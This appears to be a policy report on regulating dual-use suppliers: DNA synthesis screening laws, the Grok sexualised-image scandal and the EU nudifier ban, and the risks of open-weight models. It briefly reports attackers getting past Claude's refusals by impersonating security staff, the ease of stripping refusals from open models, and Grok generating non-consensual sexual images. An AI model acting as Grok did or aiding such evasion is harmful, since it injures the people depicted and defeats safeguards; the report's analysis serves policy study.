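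Reputation is one reason companies screen. Epstein and colleagues write that companies know a disaster involving synthetic DNA would damage the whole industry's future sales. The largest companies have the most to lose, so they can have good reason to screen even when smaller rivals don't. In Varian's terms, their ratio of benefit to cost is higher.

Companies also worried about legal liability. Since 2004, American law has punished the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox with 25 years to life in prison, and manufacturers feared they might unknowingly help a customer commit this crime. Some had organised in 2006, partly to influence regulation before a disaster led to rules they considered worse.

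Customers can push in the same direction. IFP spoke to at least one German provider that had begun using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Companies that hire ships put similar pressure on shipowners. But most DNA buyers don't need to care whether the seller screens other people's orders, so this pressure depends largely on what governments and other funders demand.

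Shared tools have made screening cheaper. Consortium members use a common database of regulated pathogens, and two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, offer free screening software to anyone, so few companies can still argue that checking sequences is too expensive. Customer checks still cost more, but at $1.18 each they would add less than 2% to the price of a typical order.

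These incentives kept a group of large companies screening but did not bring in everyone else. The consortium tightened its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. The industry's common standard probably rose over those years, but the tests suggest that the access floor stayed very low.

Companies that screen would prefer a law that forces their rivals to do the same. Carmakers that already met California's standards had a similar interest in a national rule. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support mandatory screening but warn that it could favour large companies, which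 find compliance easier.

### From guidance to law

The US government first published guidance for DNA sellers in 2010 and widened it in 2023, but both versions were voluntary. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that put the obligation on buyers. Anyone with federal life sciences funding would be allowed to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The companies only had to declare that they followed it.

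The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework by August and to plan how to extend screening beyond federally funded research. The replacement arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA) with software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers, so they can no longer just vouch for themselves. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years.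 The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A person planning an attack is unlikely to pay with a federal grant, so the policy can stop that person only if suppliers screen everyone. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen them all, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to screen. Grant holders will also need to know which suppliers are certified, and that information could make it easier for misusers to find uncertified ones.

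Some laboratories don't order DNA because they make it themselves with a benchtop synthesizer. As with a downloaded AI model, the seller no longer sees what the customer does with the product. The new policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But it applies only to new machines, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines.

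Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A bipartisan Senate bill from January 2026 would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and customers. NTI, which campaigns against nuclear and biological threats, wants lawmakers to combine this bill with a similar House effort and pass the result soon after the next Congress begins in January 2027.

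| Jurisdiction | Measure | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | All companies selling in the country | Introduced January 2026, not passed |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected 2027 |
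| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody (voluntary) | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private companies | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |

The EU proposal is the toughest of these. According to Mehta and Hopkins, national authorities would audit sellers and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. Britain has named mandatory screening as a priority but has not yet required it. IFP cites an analysis that found a British mandate would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost, mostly by reducing the risk of a pandemic. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack, which nobody knows.

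China has the most sellers and no national screening rules, although large companies such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the consortium. American rules may lead some of the others to screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies have a strong reason to qualify for that market. But a funding condition affects only companies that want federally funded customers, and even a law covering all American sales would not affect a company that sells only elsewhere, just as port inspectors cannot inspect tankers that never visit their ports.

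Even universal screening might offer less protection in future. In October 2025 researchers showed that AI tools could design harmful sequences that some screening software missed, though a patch caught all but 3% of them. The day after the new American policy appeared, Sentinel Bio wrote that advances in laboratory techniques had made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) still expect better screening to work, but say they would give it lower priority if technology made it much less reliable.

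## Grok's sexualised images and the laws that followed

The largest DNA synthesis companies have at least promised to screen their orders, and most of the sellers that haven't are probably small. But one of the most permissive suppliers of AI-made sexual images was very large. At the end of 2025, Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, began turning photos of real people into sexual images for users who asked, and posted the results in public. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X.

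Before Grok produced sexualised images, small websites known as nudifiers would already make a fake nude from a photo of anyone. The access floor for this kind of abuse was therefore very low, and Grok could hardly lower it further. But average exposure rose, because X's users no longer had to look for a tool, and anyone who had posted a photo there could become a target.

xAI had loosened its image tools during 2025. Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, gained a "spicy" mode for sexual material. Few people were checking the results. Grok's safety team, whose job was to prevent major harms, reportedly had two or three members for most of the year, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. An outside estimate put Grok's audience at 83.5 million people a month by the last quarter.

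### How many images Grok made

Requests for Grok to alter photos of women and children grew in late December. Interest then surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a joke picture of himself that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

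Many of these images were harmless, so Conger and colleagues had to estimate how many were sexual. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days that began on 29 December. Its AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then scaled these counts up to the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted:

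estimated total = (images counted ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million

This gives about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 showed children. Sampling error could move the total by about 1% either way. The figure for children is based on 101 images, so its 95% range is wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 such images, but 23,000 is the middle of the range.

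The AI tool's mistakes, especially in judging age, could affect the estimate more than sampling error. CCDH's definition of a sexualized image was also broad, covering people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes images made from text alone, without a photo of anyone.

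A third group, AI Forensics, reached a similar result earlier. It published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January, while Grok was still generating these images in large numbers.

| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
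| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

These figures don't measure how many of the images were illegal. Australia's online safety regulator said in January that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. But even the lowest estimate works out at more than 8,000 sexualised images of women an hour. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though the comparison is rough because videos take more work to make than still images.

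The jump suggests that many of the people who misused Grok had never bothered to use a nudifier, since Grok would have added few images if nudifiers had already served everyone who wanted them. In terms of the worked example about ten developers, *f*, the fraction of misusers who switch to a laxer supplier, must have been well below 1. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, similarly said that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

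### X's restrictions

On 8 January X first limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still make them. On 14 January X said the account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", but did not name the jurisdictions. Blocking by location is easy, so a strict country's rule need not spread beyond its borders as California's car standards did.

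The new limits also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, which still let people make sexual images in private, as Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January. The change therefore did much more to reduce the sexual images people came across on X than to stop a determined user from making them.

India sent X a formal notice on 2 January and demanded a report within 72 hours. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Malaysia restored access later in January after X added safeguards, and the Philippines agreed to do so after the developer promised to remove its image-manipulation tools. Indonesia lifted its block conditionally in early February.

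Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* treats the restrictions of 14 January as a rare win for regulators. The timing supports this, though bad publicity may have helped too. Musk at first laughed off the trend, and X made its main change two days after Britain opened an investigation.

The problem shrank but did not go away. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, WIRED found explicit fake images of well-known women still hosted on Grok. xAI removed the images WIRED found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). These findings show that the safeguards could fail, but they don't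 include a failure rate comparable to January's.

### The investigations in Britain and the EU

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Since March 2025 the Act has required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site.

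In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not apply at all to a chatbot that doesn't let users share content with each other, doesn't search the web and can't generate pornography. A chatbot that can make pornography has to check users' ages, but the Act does not otherwise regulate the images it makes for one person in private. Because of this gap, Ofcom could investigate images that Grok posted on X but not the creation of illegal images in Grok's own app. The company could have moved all of this activity from X to the app without leaving the country.

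Ofcom's investigation has been slow. In February it announced an audit of X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In May it accepted commitments from X, but these concerned hate and terrorist content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that Ofcom had found some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and that X fixed this. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without reaching findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

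The case was still open in October, and Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X. It promised another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this for manipulated sexual images, and has widened an older inquiry into how X recommends posts, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, still treats the outcome of the new case as undecided.

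Other authorities are acting under different laws. The British and Irish data protection regulators have opened investigations, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. In France, the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit raided X's office on 3 February and summoned Musk for questioning in April.

In the United States, California's governor and attorney general demanded answers from xAI on 14 January, and the attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Private plaintiffs have also sued. Vergnolle cites accusations that xAI trained its model on child sexual abuse material and lacked industry-standard guardrails. The Take It Down Act, a federal law from May 2025, had already made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of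 a victim's request.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The investigations of X concern one company, but the EU has adopted a more general rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

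A company may not put such a system on the EU market in either of two cases:

- The system's purpose is to make this material, as with a nudifier.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this.

The second case is the relevant one for a general chatbot such as Grok. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

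This resembles the negligence rule that Varian proposed for weakest-link systems, with fines in place of damages. The level of due care can also rise over time. If the better developers improve their filters, a developer that doesn't improve its own may fall below the legal minimum, and it can't defend itself by pointing to a laxer rival. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

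The ban does not cover partly nude images in which the intimate parts are covered and nothing sexually explicit takes place, though such images helped cause the outcry. CCDH included images of people in swimwear and underwear in its count of 3 million, so many of those would probably fall outside the ban. Other laws, such as those on privacy or harassment, may still apply to them.

Some digital rights groups think the ban is too broad. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations, supports action against this abuse but warns that developers may filter too much, which could affect sex workers, sexual health information and lawful images of consenting adults. It also argues that a developer should not be liable merely because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system. The law partly meets this objection because it requires reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones.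 But developers must allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, so leaving a well-known jailbreak unfixed could count against them. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### How far Grok caused the new laws

The Commission's November 2025 bill did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" and says a coalition of 57 members of Parliament backed it. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, steered the measure through Parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Negotiators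 agreed the final text on 7 May.

The law's preamble refers to the "widespread use" of such systems and to nudification apps in general, without naming Grok. But nudifiers had existed for years without prompting a ban, and two EU institutions added one within three months of the flood of Grok images. Lawmakers also appear to have acted in haste. EDRi complains that they bypassed the AI Act's yearly review, through which the Commission can propose new prohibitions. Grok was very probably the main reason the ban came when it did, though an older campaign against nudifiers might have led to one later.

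British law had moved further before the scandal. Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime, and in June 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which made it a crime to create such images without consent or ask for them. The new offence took effect on 6 February 2026, so the scandal could have affected its timing but not its content. On 18 December 2025, shortly before the flood of images, the government had announced plans to ban nudification tools.

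| Rule | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on very large platforms | In force | Commission investigating X |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Not in the proposed law | In force since 2 December |
| UK duties on platforms about illegal content | In force | Ofcom investigating X |
| UK offence of creating intimate images without consent | Enacted but not in force | In force since 6 February |

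In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The law that contains the EU ban was mainly intended to postpone other parts of the AI Act. Rules for AI in fields such as employment, education and migration were due to apply in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards arrived late, which made compliance harder than expected. EDRi sees the delay as a concession to industry and calls the EU "a champion in a race to the bottom". The scandal over one permissive product thus led the EU to tighten its rules on that kind of harm, even as it delayed rules on less visible harms.

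### New law or better enforcement

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the ones it had. X has published three yearly risk reports under the DSA, and none assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In Vergnolle's view, Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. If a regulator had insisted on this in 2025, X might have found the problem before its users did.

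In X's case, this argument is persuasive. Neither regulator has decided the case yet, even though Vergnolle considers child sexual abuse material the area where illegality is least in doubt. She also notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less. Other countries gave in to similar pressure when they exempted American companies from much of the global minimum tax, and a new ban would not protect regulators from such pressure.

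But the older laws do not cover every supplier. The DSA's risk-assessment duties apply only to the largest services, so they do not bind a small nudifier. Britain's Act does not control what Grok's own app makes in private. Experts told Reuters in January that the AI Act had no provision on nude images of adults beyond a duty to disclose deepfakes. The new ban fills part of this gap because it applies to the tool itself, whatever the supplier's size and whether or not the user shares the result.

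On the first morning of the ban, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test could not show whether the sites would have refused a photo of a real person who had not consented. Most seemed to rely on a tick-box where users declare that they have permission. Under the law, such a tool should collect and demonstrate consent reliably, which a tick-box can hardly do.

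These sites have less to lose from a fine than X does, especially if their owners are anonymous or live outside Europe. Regulators have more influence over the companies the sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. On 2 December the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. This approach works only on suppliers that need services the regulator has power over.

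The ban may have less effect on the underlying models. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ban still applies to the sites, because undressing people is their purpose, but closing one would not stop someone else from building another on the same model. EDRi points out that European companies may still develop tools that the AI Act bans and sell them abroad. The ban therefore restricts buyers in the EU more than buyers elsewhere.

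### What rivals did

The makers of the other large chatbots kept a stricter rule than xAI's during the weeks when Grok was drawing the most attention. For the tests of Grok that they published in February, the news agency's reporters tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. If a permissive developer lowers the common standard, these chatbots should have started to accept such requests.

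Rules on adult content in general have loosened somewhat. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, a date the company then missed. His announcement came more than two months before the flood of sexualised images on X, so the flood can't explain it. xAI had introduced its own adult features earlier in the year, and OpenAI may have had them in mind. But Altman did not mention Grok in the announcement, and he presented the change as treating adults like adults.

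A developer can permit written erotica and still refuse to generate images that undress real people without their consent. Erotica mostly concerns the customer's own choices, while these images harm someone else. Rivals could therefore compete with xAI for customers who want adult material without copying the behaviour that prompted regulators to act against Grok.

They also had less to gain from copying it. X earns money when people post and browse, so a tool that fills the site with provocative images can make money even if nobody subscribes to use it. OpenAI sells a chatbot that people mostly use in private. Of xAI's large rivals, Meta has the most similar business, but its model refused too.

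### What the scandal cost xAI

X did not obviously lose users. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention Grok's images, and some of the traffic must have come from the United States' capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. But French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they are right, weak safeguards had some value to the company even as governments opened cases against it.

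Apple and Google prohibit apps that make this kind of material and had removed nudifiers by other developers. But both still offered Grok and X on 22 January, according to Engadget, despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other campaigners. Removing X would have upset many more customers than removing an obscure app, so a large permissive developer has some protection that a small one lacks.

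xAI's standing with the US government did not suffer much either. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks.

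## Open-weight models: a release that cannot be withdrawn

X restricted Grok less than two weeks after India sent the company a formal notice. It could do so because the model ran on computers X controlled. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that option because it cannot control the copies people download.

A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its filters after a failure and take the model down. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that publishing the weights permanently removes these controls. Users can often easily undo a model's refusal training, and refusals hardly hindered AISI's hacking tests even so. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI assessed, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's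 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Some control survives in practice. The largest open models need expensive computers, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers. But someone who wants to misuse a model can look for a less careful host or rent the computers directly. Smaller models can run on home computers. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less.

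Honest users benefit from the same permanence. AISI notes that they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Safety researchers, including some at AISI, also need the weights for certain experiments.

A developer's last chance to act is before it releases the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

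### How far open models trail closed ones

Users can strip out an open model's refusals, so once an open model has a dangerous ability, there is almost no barrier to accessing it. Until then, a misuser has to get past a closed model's safeguards. The barrier therefore depends on how far the best open model trails the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93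 days because no better open model had come out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give October scores on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that covers only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160. It fell between GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165, so it was six to seven months behind. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. The gap would have been roughly five months if measured at the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due.

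AISI has made two estimates. The later one, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), finds that the open model performs about as well as a closed model from June.

| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
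| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months when the weights came out |

AISI's July range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and CAISI found the same. On a simulated attack through a company's whole network, its closest match was almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025, and by December it had broadly held. Danger can grow even if the gap stays steady, because open models keep gaining the abilities that closed ones had a few months before.

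Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

An average can also hide a large gap in one skill. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. In July, American and British government testers gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

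### How long a safeguard lasts

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Suppose a closed developer releases a model with a new dangerous ability and blocks its misuse. Let

- *L* be the number of months before an open model has the same ability,
- *D* be the number of months that defenders need to protect against it,
- *h* be the number of months of early access that the developer gives defenders before the release.

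The public is then exposed for

D − L − h

months, or not at all if this is zero or less. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Time needed to build defences | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 6-month lag and 2 months' early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 36 months | 33 | 30 | 28 |

A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, which would put software in the top row. But users also have to install the fix, which can itself show attackers where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For software, *D* therefore has to include the time until users are running the corrected version.

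Biology may belong in the bottom row. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that capable models could help someone turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defending against them would take years. If he is right, a lag of a few months would help very little, and the safeguards on closed models couldn't protect the public for long unless open developers also kept this ability out of their models.

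As in the example of the ten developers, a closed developer's safeguard still stops some of the misusers who don't switch. Suppose the closed model stays in use for *T* months, people try to misuse it at a steady rate, and a fraction *f* of them move to the open model as soon as it is available. Compared with a world without the open model, the safeguard keeps this share of its benefit:

[L + (1 − f)(T − L)] / T

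For a model in use for a year and a lag of three months, the share is 75% if a third of misusers switch and 25% if all of them do. A six-month lag raises these figures to 83% and 50%.

### Whether misusers switch

Cost is little obstacle to switching to an open-weight model. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, but that model did not get as far.

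Even so, some skilled attackers have kept using closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as staff of a security company. They could have used a Chinese open-weight model without any developer monitoring them, and presumably chose Claude because it was better at the work. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, misusers have a reason to keep using a strict developer's models, and the developer has a chance of catching them.

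Other attackers have used open models. That same month, Google's threat researchers described malware that queried a language model for instructions while it ran. Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had built one such program to use Alibaba's open-weight Qwen through a hosting service. Another, apparently still experimental, used Google's own Gemini. OpenAI had reported in October that some of the groups it banned seemed to be using several companies' models. That fits GovAI's point that people misusing AI may gain from combining models.

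The clearest case of offenders moving to open models involves sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, reported that offenders were downloading image models and running them offline. They needed only a model that could draw a realistic picture and would not refuse. Some nudification sites likewise use Qwen. How far open models lag behind the best ones matters little for this kind of abuse, because open models passed the necessary level years ago.

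Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in March 2023 that criminals might turn to "dark" language models built without safeguards. Measuring how many have done so is much harder. A developer that bans an account doesn't see where its owner goes next, and someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with a developer. Threat reports from AI companies therefore mostly cover misuse of their own closed models. AISI's tests measure what open models can do, not who uses them. To estimate *f*, researchers would need to follow people after a refusal, perhaps through seized computers or criminal forums, and even then they would mostly see those who got caught.

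The cases suggest that *f* is high for tasks that closed models refuse and an old model can do well enough, and lower for tasks that need the best model available, at least until an open model catches up.

### How much risk an open model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made an early case for openness in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that critics should judge an open model by its marginal risk, measured against closed models, web search and existing defences. Most of the research they reviewed had not done so. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

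Their judgement about hacking predates models that can build working attacks on a browser. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, still thinks critics exaggerated the danger. In early October, Lambert (2026) argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. When he wrote, GLM-5.3, which he considered similarly capable, had been available for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, so the comparison is close but not exact.

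A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", came later that month. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" understated the expense and hard work ahead. The disclosures don't settle whether the argument is right, because Lambert does not attribute them to open models, and each one gives defenders a chance to fix something as well as giving attackers a target. A flaw is also only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, a hacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

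Critics of open release think it undoes work that closed developers have already done. AISI acknowledges the benefits of openness but calls the risk of misuse from a dangerous open model "persistent and irreversible". When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it warned that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. By June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there was little point in debating who should have access to Mythos, because freely available models were catching up. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

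The two sides disagree partly about how well closed models' safeguards work. An open model that is three months behind the closed ones adds no new ability to the world, but it provides existing ability without the safeguards. Its release changes little if a determined person could already get past those safeguards, as Kapoor and colleagues' method would show, but it matters a great deal if they stop most people. The effect can also differ between hacking, where defenders gain from the same models, and biology, where a better model does not quickly produce a vaccine.

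### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. The model came close enough to the best American models to alarm Washington. The Commerce Department had considered blocking Chinese companies' models the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Within days of the launch, the administration was reportedly reviving the idea.

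On 24 July, two groups of companies objected to restricting open-weight models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban on Chinese open models would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. The larger companies' letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opposed early restrictions on downloadable models in general and did not mention China. It argued that open weights strengthen competition, lower costs and spread the gains from AI more widely, and that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can break into them or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail.

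According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter began with 25 company signatories and had 235 by 2 August. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had become news, and Anthropic did not sign.

On 27 July Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic wants governments to keep powerful chips out of authoritarian hands, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a company copy some of a rival's abilities cheaply.

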